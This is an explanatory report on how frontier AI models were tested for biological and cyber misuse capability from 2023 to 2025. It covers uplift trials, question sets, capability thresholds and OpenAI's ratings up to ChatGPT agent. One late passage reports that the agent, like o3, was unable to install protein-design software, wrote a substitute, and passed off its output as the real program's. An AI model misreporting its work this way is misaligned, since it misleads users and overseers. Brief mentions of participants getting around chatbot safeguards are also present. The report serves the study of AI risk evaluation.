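# How assessments of biology and cyber capability rose across frontier AI models, 2023 to 2025

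## How developers and governments test for dangerous biology and cyber capability

Companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, test them for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, mainly in biology and cyber. The main concerns are that a model could help a person without specialist experience make and spread a dangerous disease, break into computer networks, or make human attackers much faster at doing so. Developers publish their findings in a system card, a report on safety tests that accompanies a new model. Most of the assessments from 2023 to 2025 came from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini.

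Developers at first reported that their models added little or nothing to the danger. By the end of 2025, some of the same companies said they could no longer rule out that their models could seriously help someone cause harm. Whether this change was gradual enough to give usable warning depends partly on how the tests work and partly on what the companies had promised to do about the results.

Governments also test models. The UK AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It sometimes gets access to models before public release, and it reports trends without naming the model behind each score. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It tests models under voluntary agreements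 with developers, mainly for national-security risks such as cyber attacks and biological weapons.

### Uplift

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources, usually the internet alone. In a hypothetical trial, 100 students attempt a laboratory exercise, half with only the internet and half with the internet and a model. Five students in the first group succeed and ten in the second. The uplift is 10 percentage points as a difference, or 2 as a ratio.

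The ratio and the difference can diverge widely. A rise from 80% to 90% is also 10 points, but the ratio is only 1.125, while a rise from 1% to 2% is a doubling that adds one success per hundred attempts. The ratio measures how much an existing risk grows in proportion, while the difference measures how many more people succeed. Researchers also report odds ratios, which look like ordinary ratios but are larger when the success rate rises. In the invented trial, the odds go from 5 in 45 to 10 in 40, a factor of 2.25. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol. That figure alone could mean a rise from 10% to 34% or from 40% to 76%.

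Measuring a model's help against "other resources" also requires a fixed baseline. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the tools available in 2021, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses a world without generative AI. If developers compared each model only with the one before it, each increase in help could look harmless while the total kept growing.

### The kinds of test

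Question sets are the least expensive tests. The UK institute keeps two private sets, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Software can grade the answers, so testers can repeat the tests on every new model. A poor score is quite good evidence of safety, because a model that gets the basics wrong is unlikely to help a beginner complete a long project. A good score is much weaker evidence of danger, because textbooks contain the same facts and reading them alone doesn't make someone competent in a laboratory.

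Troubleshooting questions, which describe an experiment that has gone wrong and ask what to do, come closer to testing what beginners lack. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and rarely write down, so a model that supplies it removes an obstacle that a search engine does not. The UK institute has a version with photographs, worded the way a novice would ask for help. These questions still don't test whether a real novice would notice the fault, photograph the right thing and carry out the advice.

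Writing a complete laboratory protocol, with step-by-step instructions, is harder than answering isolated questions because the model has to keep a long plan consistent. The UK institute scores protocols out of ten, and a score under five means at least one essential component is missing. Its staff also checked selected protocols in a real laboratory, because a plan can look sound to a grader and still fail in practice. Even a sound protocol takes practical laboratory skill to carry out.

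Cyber tests have the advantage that success is easy to verify. In a capture-the-flag task, the solver must recover a hidden string from a deliberately vulnerable system. Testers rank the tasks by the human experience they require. On the UK institute's scale, an apprentice has one to three years of professional experience, a practitioner three to ten, and an expert at least ten. Testers can also use the results to estimate a model's time horizon, a method that comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model completes at a set success rate, commonly 50%. The weakness of capture-the-flag tasks is that the solver knows somebody planted a flaw, whereas an attacker has no guarantee that a real system contains one.

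A cyber range addresses part of that objection. It is a simulated network in which the model must carry out a long chain of attack steps, and one of the UK institute's ranges has nine flags along the way. A model that gets each of nine independent steps right 80% of the time completes the whole chain in about 13% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it in about 63%. Steady improvement on single tasks can therefore appear as a sudden jump on a range, which makes range results less useful as an early warning. Many ranges also have no human defenders, so success on them is weaker evidence that a model could attack a network that people are monitoring.

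These tests find only what their designers thought to look for. In expert probing, or red-teaming, specialists question a model at length and judge whether its help would get somebody past a real obstacle. OpenAI counts this among its "deep dives", slower studies that check the results of its automated tests. Experts can catch an answer that sounds right but would ruin the experiment. However, their judgments are hard to score and hard to repeat on the next model. Experts also know what to ask, unlike novices.

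Controlled trials with people give the strongest evidence because they measure uplift directly. Researchers assign some participants to work with a model and others to work with only the internet, then compare their results. Trials in a working laboratory are more informative than trials in which participants only write a plan. But trials are slow and usually small, and they use harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. Volunteers may also try less hard, or for less time, than a determined attacker would. The model may be a generation old by the time the results are in.

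### Reading a score

Most published scores come with an expert baseline, the score that human specialists get on the same test. These baselines are lower than a newcomer might guess. Biology specialists, most with doctorates, scored 38% on the UK institute's biology questions, which its staff designed to be difficult. A model "60% above" that baseline therefore scores about 61%. Beating specialists on a written test also does not show that a novice using the model can do what the specialists do.

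Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools or extra training. A model that refuses every dangerous question scores zero even if it knows the answers. OpenAI therefore tests versions that almost never refuse, at the highest settings it offers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) commits the company to testing models without their safety training and to allowing for the tools a realistic attacker would have. But in a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) conceded that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering, though it judged a large underestimate unlikely.

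Better elicitation can raise a model's test performance without any change to the model. The UK institute spent two weeks improving one leading model's scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organizes its work, and performance on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Attackers can make the same kind of improvement after release, which is why OpenAI treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

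A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do at that task, assuming the answers had not leaked into its training data. It is not a lower bound on harm, because a software flaw planted for a test is easier to exploit than a real one, and a good lab protocol may be useless to the person who reads it. The tests can therefore understate a model's ability and overstate the danger at the same time, and nobody has a reliable way to work out the combined effect of these errors.

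A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them. If one model gets 48 questions out of 50 and its successor gets 49, the test cannot distinguish a small improvement from a huge one. While models were failing the question sets, a developer could clear a model by citing its low score. Once models pass, the developer must either run slower and more expensive tests or admit that it doesn't know whether the model has dangerous capabilities.

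### The threshold systems

A capability threshold is a level of ability, which the developer sets in advance, at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, rated each field of risk Low, Medium, High or Critical. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, Low meant "comparable utility to existing resources" such as textbooks. Medium meant better help for experts, and High meant serious help for people with basic training. Critical covered, among other things, help that would let anyone create a known threat. OpenAI would release only models that scored Medium or below with safeguards in place.

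The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework kept the High and Critical levels and dropped Low and Medium, which OpenAI described as "not operationally involved" in its work. Models rated High now require safeguards before release. Models rated Critical require them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what those safeguards should be. Without the Medium rating, outsiders no longer have a formal public sign that a model is partway up the scale.

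Since October 2024, Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) have been grades of safeguards, and the thresholds that trigger them have had separate names. ASL-2 was the standard for all of Anthropic's models when its May 2025 policy took effect. ASL-3 adds defenses against persistent attempts at misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The biology threshold that triggers ASL-3 is called CBRN-3. A higher threshold, CBRN-4, concerns help to state weapons programs. In the May 2025 policy, Anthropic set no threshold for cyber capability but promised to keep assessing it.

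Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and defines them as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (February 2025) used fairly concrete wording, which the September revision replaced with a more general test of expected harm.

| Developer and date | Biology threshold | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 (High) | Help that enables "anyone with basic training in a relevant field" to create a CBRN threat, or an expert to develop a new one | Working exploits "against hardened targets without human intervention", or whole operations from a detailed plan |
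| OpenAI, April 2025 (High) | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats | Removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" |
| Anthropic, May 2025 (CBRN-3) | Ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" create or obtain, and deploy, CBRN weapons | None |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 (level 1) | Ability to "significantly assist a low-resourced actor", substantially increasing the ability to cause mass casualties | Cost reductions of "an order of magnitude or more" for high-impact attacks; a separate level for cheap, automated attacks on weakly defended organizations |
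| Google, September 2025 (level 1) | Uplift to "low to medium resourced actors", with added expected harm "at severe scale" | "Sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks", with added expected harm "at severe scale" |

The biology rows all describe roughly the same person, somebody with some training and few resources, but they differ in how much that person must achieve. OpenAI's novice has to create a threat, while Anthropic's has to deploy one as well. The cyber rows have much less in common. Evaluators could at least try to measure Google's February test, a tenfold cut in cost. It is much harder to estimate "expected harm" from a score on a hacking task, so the decision depends more on the judgment of whoever makes it.

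A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses ASLs only to describe safeguards already in place and sets separate biology thresholds for known and novel weapons. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the two Critical Capability Levels unchanged and adds a lower CBRN tier for attacks that would do "significant but not severe harm".

Even the mandatory rules are the companies' own, and the companies can rewrite them. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival. Google may consider other companies' models when deciding whether a release adds much risk. By 2026 Anthropic had separated the steps it would take regardless of competitors from a stricter set that it recommended for the whole industry but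 would not promise to follow alone.

### Dangerous, or not shown to be safe

In the invented trial described earlier, there were five successes in 50 without the model and ten in 50 with it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +24 percentage points. The trial therefore shows neither that the model helps nor that it is harmless, since the data are compatible both with no effect and with a model that more than triples the success rate. What a developer should do next depends on whether the burden of proof is to show harm or to show safety.

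Anthropic's 2025 policy requires staff to make the case that a model is well short of the threshold, and if they cannot, "we will act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Treating a model this way is called a precautionary designation. Anthropic expected such cases, noting that for a substantial period it might be unable to show either that a model is close to a threshold or that it is safely below one. OpenAI's 2025 framework is less explicit about the burden of proof. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the test results with "holistic judgment" and can find the threshold crossed, find it not crossed, or ask for more research.

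A precautionary designation therefore depends on the available evidence as well as the model. Better trials might have cleared the same model and delayed the designation. A saturated question set brings it forward, even if what a novice can do has not changed.

### Lead time

Lead time is the time between the first public notice that a threshold may soon be crossed and the date a model is treated as having crossed it. If a developer warns in January that its next models may reach High and applies that rating in June, the lead time is five months. In the cases that follow, a warning counts as usable if the lead time is longer than the time needed to prepare. Five months is enough to build a missing safeguard that takes four months, but not one that takes eight.

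From early on, developers wanted their tests to give advance warning of dangerous capability. In 2023 OpenAI promised to forecast risks so that it could "develop lead times on safety and security measures". Google sets alert thresholds, which are test scores below a Critical Capability Level meant to flag a model before its successor reaches that level. Anthropic's first policy called for a safety buffer, with tests sensitive enough to give warning while a model was still a sixfold scale-up short of dangerous capability. Anthropic dropped the fixed number in October 2024 because, it said, the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. It also admitted that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish the buffer.

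Preparation time is harder to pin down, and it depends on who is preparing. Developers need to put filters, monitoring and tighter security around their weights in place. At least one public date marks the start of such preparation, October 2024, when Anthropic published non-binding plans for its ASL-3 safeguards before any of its models required them. Hospitals, vaccine makers and maintainers of old software need longer. The relevant period for them is what the UK institute calls an "adaptation buffer", the time between defenders anticipating a capability and attackers being able to use it.

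## GPT-4 and the first human trials on biological threats

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, nine months before it published any capability thresholds. Its evidence on biology came from specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks, who questioned early versions of the model. OpenAI concluded in its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) that access to GPT-4 is "an insufficient condition for proliferation", because an attacker would still need materials and laboratory equipment that are often hard to get.

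The testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to search engines. They finished sooner with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, without losing accuracy. OpenAI thought this would matter most to people without formal scientific training. But many answers were too vague to use or contained mistakes that would have delayed an attacker, and longer answers had more errors. The testers could not get the model to design new biochemical substances.

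The estimate of hours saved is a rough impression. Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*, interviewed one of the testers, a specialist in international conflict who had spent about ten hours with the model, and noted that no one had rigorously compared its speed with that of other methods. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the early studies, lists a 2023 exercise in which 9 to 12 undergraduates used chatbots. The organizers saw a potential for uplift but could not measure any, because they had no comparison group working with only the internet.

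### OpenAI's trial of 100 people

OpenAI ran that comparison itself and published the results in January 2024 as *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (an LLM is a large language model, such as GPT-4). Of the 100 participants, 50 had doctorates in biology and professional laboratory experience, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, OpenAI randomly gave half the participants only the internet and half the internet plus GPT-4, which made four groups of 25.

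Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Each task involved a different agent and process, so that nobody could assemble a complete plan from the answers. Participants wrote their answers in supervised sessions of up to five hours, and most finished in about three.

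Graders scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which answers came from people with access to GPT-4. Accuracy meant including all the key steps, completeness meant including the tacit details that make those steps work, and innovation meant finding new approaches. OpenAI also recorded how long participants took and how hard they found each task. Anyone who missed an early step got no credit for the more advanced steps after it, since in practice the work would have failed there. Walsh (2024), who reviewed the trial in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected that someone who made one early mistake could score about as badly as someone who got nothing right.

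Experts with GPT-4 scored on average 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts with only the internet. Students gained 0.25 points for accuracy and 0.41 for completeness. OpenAI cautioned that the completeness gain might reflect only longer answers, because models write down details that people find but leave out. Innovation scores were low in every group. GPT-4 did not save time, but each task took only 20 to 30 minutes, so there was little time to save.

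Experts and students used different versions of GPT-4, so the larger gain among experts does not show that the model helps experts more than beginners. Experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions, while students had the standard version, and some spent much of their time trying to get around its safeguards. The students were also better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25, so the trial provides little evidence about the novices described in later thresholds.

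OpenAI reported that none of the gains was statistically significant. By convention, a gain is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. OpenAI ran one-sided tests, which look only for improvement, for each measure, task and group. It then applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. OpenAI did not state the resulting threshold, but it would be 0.5% for the ten comparisons of accuracy alone (five tasks and two groups) and 0.1% for the fifty comparisons across all five measures. OpenAI summarized the effect of GPT-4 as "at most a mild uplift".

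### RAND's red teams

In the same month, RAND, a nonprofit research organization, published a trial that required much more work from far fewer groups. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 45 researchers played attackers in teams of three. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan for a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios.

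The main comparison involved twelve teams. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a chatbot that RAND labeled LLM A, and one had the internet and a different chatbot, LLM B. RAND did not name the models, which were current in the summer of 2023. Most teams included someone with biology experience and someone who knew language models well.

Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They discussed their disagreements and then scored again. RAND multiplied the biological and operational scores and took the square root, so a plan that scored 5 on one and 1 on the other got 2.2 overall, less than a plan that scored 3 on both.

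| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams without one. If the chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time (p = 0.64). No plan in any group was good enough to use.

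Each cell of the table has only one team, so nobody can separate the chatbot's effect from differences between the teams. LLM A's team scored 1.23 points higher than the internet-only team in scenario 4 and 1.20 points lower in scenario 3. RAND added three more teams to scenario 3, and their scores differed even more. Two teams with little knowledge of biology or chatbots scored 2.12 and 1.25. A team skilled at getting around chatbots' safeguards scored 5.24, the highest of all, but RAND attributed this to the team's diligent reading of the scientific literature. That team's plan also skipped the discussion round that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. RAND had no inexperienced team using only the internet, so its trial could not show whether a chatbot helps novices.

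The chatbots' safeguards also affected the result. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the web. RAND tested no model with its safeguards removed, so its finding describes the products as sold in 2023. Walsh noted that a nonprofit does not automatically get access to a modified model like the one OpenAI gave its experts, while a company that tests its own model has an apparent conflict of interest.

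### What a small trial can miss

Mouton and colleagues wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". RAND reported a t-value of −0.49, which is the gap divided by its standard error, so the standard error was about 0.45 points. For 12 teams, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.23 standard errors, or about one point, to either side of the gap, from −1.2 to +0.8. The data are therefore consistent with chatbots making the plans much worse, and with chatbots making them better by up to 0.8 points, more than a fifth of the internet-only average. The trial did give evidence against a larger average gain, at least for those models and teams.

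Mouton and colleagues estimated that their trial could have detected a change of about 1.0 point, the smallest observed gap that would have counted as statistically significant. If the true gain had been exactly one point, the trial would have found no significant difference about half the time.

The chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size is known as its power, and researchers can calculate it in advance. According to *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, a methods guide, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

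n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / Δ)²

Here Δ is the true gain and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the gain. If GPT-4 added one point on a task and scores had a standard deviation of two points, the formula would give 63 people per group, but OpenAI had 25. With 25 per group, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect the gain about 54% of the time. After a correction for ten comparisons, that falls to about 19%, so about four in five trials would show no significant difference even though the model helped.

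OpenAI acknowledged that its trial could detect only very large effects. It had limited the number of participants partly because of cost, and partly because each additional participant would learn something about making biological threats. Small trials have remained common for such reasons, and it is still tempting to read them as reassuring. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial with a large outlier and no statistically significant result, yet concludes that neither of the two models tested offers novices material help.

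To show that a model's help is negligible, researchers need a different kind of test, in which they decide beforehand how large a gain would matter and then show that the true gain is very probably smaller. *Replication of null results*, a 2024 statistics paper, recommends this method, called equivalence testing, for finding evidence that an effect is absent. OpenAI could not have used it in January 2024 because, as the company said, nobody knew what size of gain would be dangerous.

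### The dispute over the correction

OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the gain in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested only that measure and not corrected for multiple comparisons. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that this was the proper test and that OpenAI had understated the risk.

The correction guards against false positives. According to *Controlling false positive rates in research and its clinical implications*, a researcher who runs ten tests at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one. A stricter threshold lowers that chance but also hides more real effects. *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, a 1998 critique, warned that with such corrections "truly important differences are deemed non-significant".

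Marcus argued that the correction for multiple comparisons is suited to researchers who try many comparisons without a hypothesis and report whichever one is significant. OpenAI, he said, had one obvious question, whether people are more accurate with GPT-4, and one test would have answered it. He also pointed out that nine of the ten accuracy comparisons favored GPT-4, including all five among experts, and put the chance of the expert result occurring by luck at 1 in 32. That figure overstates the evidence because the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 group happened to contain the better biologists, it would tend to lead on every task.

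Marcus's most alarming example helps OpenAI's case. OpenAI had also counted how many people reached 8 out of 10 on each task. On the formulation task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 did, compared with one of the 25 without it, and Marcus suggested that experts might be four times as likely to succeed with the model. But if five successes were divided at random between two equal groups, at least four would land in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. Marcus had also picked the most striking of several such comparisons, which is the problem that corrections for multiple comparisons are meant to address.

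OpenAI had run up to fifty comparisons, and at the 5% level it could have expected two or three false positives even if GPT-4 had no effect. It published the uncorrected gains and the footnote, so readers could see what the correction had changed. Correcting was reasonable for deciding which stages GPT-4 helped with, but Marcus had the better argument on whether GPT-4 helped at all. OpenAI had designed the trial as a tripwire and wrote that a false negative in this field may do much more harm than a false positive, yet a Bonferroni correction makes false negatives more common.

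To settle the question, Marcus asked for a larger trial of experts with a single preregistered test, one that researchers commit to before seeing the data.

### The baseline for later models

The two trials of 2023 AI models found that chatbots' help ranged from nothing measurable to just under one point on a ten-point scale. They tested only information and planning, with no laboratory work, and both research teams suspected that physical work was the larger obstacle. OpenAI found that step-by-step methods were already easy to find online, yet bioterrorism was rare. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 attacks with biological weapons among about 210,000 terrorist attacks in fifty years. Later researchers ran trials in the laboratory, but *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot with OpenAI's o1 model, was again too small to reach statistical significance.

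OpenAI kept the design of its GPT-4 trial for its next major model, GPT-4o. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI again worked with Gryphon Scientific on questions covering the same five stages, and it randomly assigned experts and novices to use the internet, GPT-4o, or a version of GPT-4o that did not refuse requests. OpenAI could therefore compare later models with the internet much as it had done with GPT-4.

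OpenAI still had no agreed score for when to act. It had treated 8 out of 10 for accuracy as the point of increased concern, although by its own scoring only a 10 meant that a step would succeed. It also called for more research into how much extra access to information would be dangerous. When later models scored higher, their developers could measure the increase against a baseline, but these trials had not established how large an increase would be unacceptable.

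## OpenAI's biology ratings from GPT-4o to ChatGPT agent

OpenAI had no agreed score at which to act, so it rated each model's biology capability by judgment. It rated GPT-4o Low for biological threats in August 2024. Later that year it rated o1 Medium. o1 was one of its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In July 2025 ChatGPT agent became the first model OpenAI treated as High. No trial had shown that the model could help novices make a weapon, and it scored no better than its predecessors on several tests.

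### "On the cusp"

Deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web in many steps and writes up what it finds, ran on an early version of o3, a successor to o1. In its *Deep Research System Card* (25 February 2025), OpenAI rated it Medium in biology because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. OpenAI added that several tests put its models "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats", a capability it would rate High, and that it expected them to get there in the near future. It promised more spending on safeguards and harder tests, and urged others to tighten physical security around dangerous materials. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to prepare, since a High rating could still block a release.

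The warning rested mostly on question sets, and the experts who tried deep research were less alarmed. Specialists from Signature Science, which does national-security work in the life sciences, tested whether a version without safety training could help design novel threats. They found it clearly better than o1 at connecting ideas from different parts of biology. But none of the 31 design scenarios reached a High or Critical level, and the model could not give answers that were both new and feasible. A separate group of experts thought deep research would not fully enable the average novice to create a threat.

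### Four question sets

OpenAI used the same four question sets for deep research, o3, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. The long-form biorisk questions cover the five stages of its GPT-4 trial, from ideation to release. Gryphon Scientific helped write them, and an AI model grades the answers. The virology set, from the biological risk organization SecureBio, has 350 multiple-choice questions about experiments that went wrong. ProtocolQA has 108 published laboratory protocols with a serious error planted in each, and the model being tested must explain in its own words how to fix the procedure. OpenAI also gave these questions to 19 scientists with doctorates. The tacit-knowledge set, also from Gryphon Scientific, has multiple-choice questions whose answers people normally learn only by knowing the researchers involved or by trying the protocol themselves.

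A model that browses the web can find the answers to a published test, a problem OpenAI calls contamination. A test can still fairly allow browsing, because an attacker would browse too. The virology questions are not online, and browsing raised deep research's score on them because the model found useful background. But looking up the answer to a ProtocolQA question does not show that a model could fix an unfamiliar experiment.

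| | Long-form biorisk | Virology troubleshooting | ProtocolQA, open-ended | Tacit knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert baseline | None given | 40% (average) | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) |
| GPT-4o and o1 | Below deep research | GPT-4o about 41% | No higher than 28% | Slightly below deep research |
| Deep research, February 2025 | Above 20% at every stage | Up to 62% | 28% | 68% to 72% |
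| o3, April 2025 | Above 20% at every stage | Above 40% | 43%, later revised down | Above 63%, below 80% |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Above 20% at every stage | No higher than earlier models | Highest so far, but below 42% | Above 63%, below 80% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Covers all five stages | Harder format, above 22.1% (median expert) | Below ChatGPT agent | Above 63%, below o3 |
| Main difficulty | Nearly saturated by February | Flat after February; new format in August | Published source, so answers may leak | Flat after April |

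GPT-4o's virology score of 41% is inferred from OpenAI's report that deep research gained 21% over it, assuming OpenAI meant percentage points. The scores also come from different versions of each model. A research version of deep research without safety training scored 62%, while the released product scored 55%. On the long-form questions, the released product refused so consistently that it scored zero on the steps that involve physical work.

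OpenAI called the long-form set nearly saturated once deep research scored above 20% at every stage. That is a low score for a saturated test, but OpenAI seems to have meant that the model could already put together information on all five stages. Two other sets were even less useful. Deep research scored 90% on a published benchmark of hazardous biology knowledge, where o1 had already scored 86%. Every recent OpenAI model beat the experts' 38.4% on BioLP-Bench, a published set about errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI considered both sets contaminated, and neither appears in its next assessment.

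The jump from GPT-4o to deep research on virology is therefore the clearest rise in the table, and it came before the warning. The largest later rise, on ProtocolQA, shrank when OpenAI revised o3's score. OpenAI first reported that o3 scored 43% with browsing on and its refusals removed, just above the median expert. Three months later, it lowered the score after further work to remove contaminated answers.

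### April and June 2025

OpenAI assessed o3 under its revised framework, which no longer had a Medium rating, so the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reported only that neither model reached High. It repeated the paragraph about being on the cusp almost word for word. OpenAI acknowledged that o3 could help experts plan the reproduction of a known threat. It considered the risk limited because experts already know a great deal, but thought the ability might be an early sign of what was to come.

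By then o3 had passed every expert baseline in the table except the consensus ones, which represent the experts' combined answers. OpenAI did not specify a biology score that would have earned o3 a High rating, so outsiders could see that it was close to the threshold but not how close.

On 18 June, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) gave formal notice that the company expected upcoming models to reach High, while o3 remained below it. OpenAI acknowledged that its assessments depended on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how somebody would make a biological weapon. It was investing in laboratory studies of novices doing harmless stand-in tasks, but chose not to wait for the results before putting safeguards in place. It had already added early versions of those safeguards to o3 and other models, and had used the experience to fix problems in its human review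 of suspicious accounts.

Compared with February, the June notice was more definite about the models and much more specific about the preparations. OpenAI described what its models would refuse, how it would monitor conversations and when it would suspend users. It also announced a biodefense meeting for July with government researchers and nonprofits.

### The July decision

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. It combined deep research with Operator, an OpenAI tool that clicks through websites, and could run code in a terminal. OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it would treat the launch as High in biology and chemistry, while acknowledging that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

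The four question sets gave OpenAI little reason to change the rating. The agent did not beat earlier models on virology, and like them it fell short of the expert consensus on tacit knowledge. On the long-form questions, OpenAI reported the same result for the agent as for o3 with browsing. The agent scored highest of the models on ProtocolQA, but below the median expert, and it led o3 only because OpenAI had revised o3's score down. The revised comparison is fairer, so the gain may be real, but it was the only gain in the four tests. Signature Science again tested whether the agent helped with novel threats and found no significant uplift over existing resources.

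OpenAI argued that its earlier models were already on the cusp of High and that the new one was an incremental improvement on them. Although "each recent increase in capability may appear minor", a series of them could take a model past the threshold. OpenAI therefore chose to treat the new model as though it had reached High.

Small gains can add up even when no single comparison detects them. Suppose each of three models scores four points higher than the last on a test that can only detect differences of five points or more. No comparison between consecutive models shows an improvement, but the third model is 12 points better than the starting model. The total gain is what matters here because OpenAI's framework measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021.

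Small gains add up only if they are real, though, and two of the four question sets had shown no gain since April at the latest. The argument also gives no way to tell which release crosses the line. If any improvement on a model on the cusp is enough for a High rating, OpenAI could have rated o3 High in April, when it had just improved on deep research, which OpenAI had already placed on the cusp.

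The possible harm from a mistake is a better reason for OpenAI's decision to treat ChatGPT agent as High. Wrongly treating a model as High would give some biologists unhelpful answers, while wrongly treating one as safe could lead to a mass-casualty attack. *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, making roughly this case. Barak could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but thought it would be "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive safeguards. On this view, OpenAI did not need to show that anything decisive had changed since April.

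### What outside testers found

The most direct evidence of a new ability came from SecureBio, where eight staff members worked with a version of the agent that did not refuse requests. OpenAI reported that they found the agent performed at about o3's level, but better on tasks that benefit from finding and combining many sources. SecureBio considered some of the resulting abilities qualitatively new and particularly useful to someone with bad intentions.

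The main number behind this comes from World-Class Biology, a SecureBio test of knowledge that only a few scientists have. On ten selected questions, the agent got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. If the agent had one attempt at each question and the same 15% chance as o3 of getting it right, it would get four or more right about 5% of the time, so its higher score is unlikely to be luck, but it could be.

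The choice of questions matters more, because SecureBio picked ones that o3 usually got wrong and that depend on searching the scientific literature, which is what the agent was built to do. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that o3 scored 44% on the full test. The agent's result is good evidence that it was better at finding obscure publications, but it shows little about its general knowledge of biology. The agent failed SecureBio's hard virology questions, just as o3 had. SecureBio also tried two of its other question sets, but partway through the tests, the agent began answering after a few seconds of thought instead of searching at length, and it scored below o3.

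The agent had mixed results on tests that required it to use tools. It was close to perfect at a routine DNA design task. It partly completed a simulated task about obtaining a pathogen, and got past a mistake that had usually stopped earlier models. But when it could not install a piece of protein-design software, it wrote its own substitute and passed off the output as the real program's, as o3 had also done. An attacker without the expertise to notice would have lost time on false results. Two virologists who questioned the agent for about ten hours were more impressed. It gave accurate links to obscure papers, and it could handle a request for background, experimental design and practical advice in one conversation.

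OpenAI also considered the judgment of seven biosafety and biosecurity experts, who each spent three to five hours with an unrestricted version. On average, they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. It came close to a specialist on biology questions, but technical faults and incomplete answers held it back on tasks that required it to act. The experts thought it could do days of research in minutes.

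The experts thought the agent would most benefit graduate students and researchers from neighboring fields, who already have laboratory experience and can tell a good answer from a bad one. An undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skills and judgment. The agent also made errors that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars. The experts saw the real threat as a resourceful novice who is willing to persist. Because the High threshold is about novices, this is evidence that the agent narrowly missed it, or crossed it only for an unusually determined minority.

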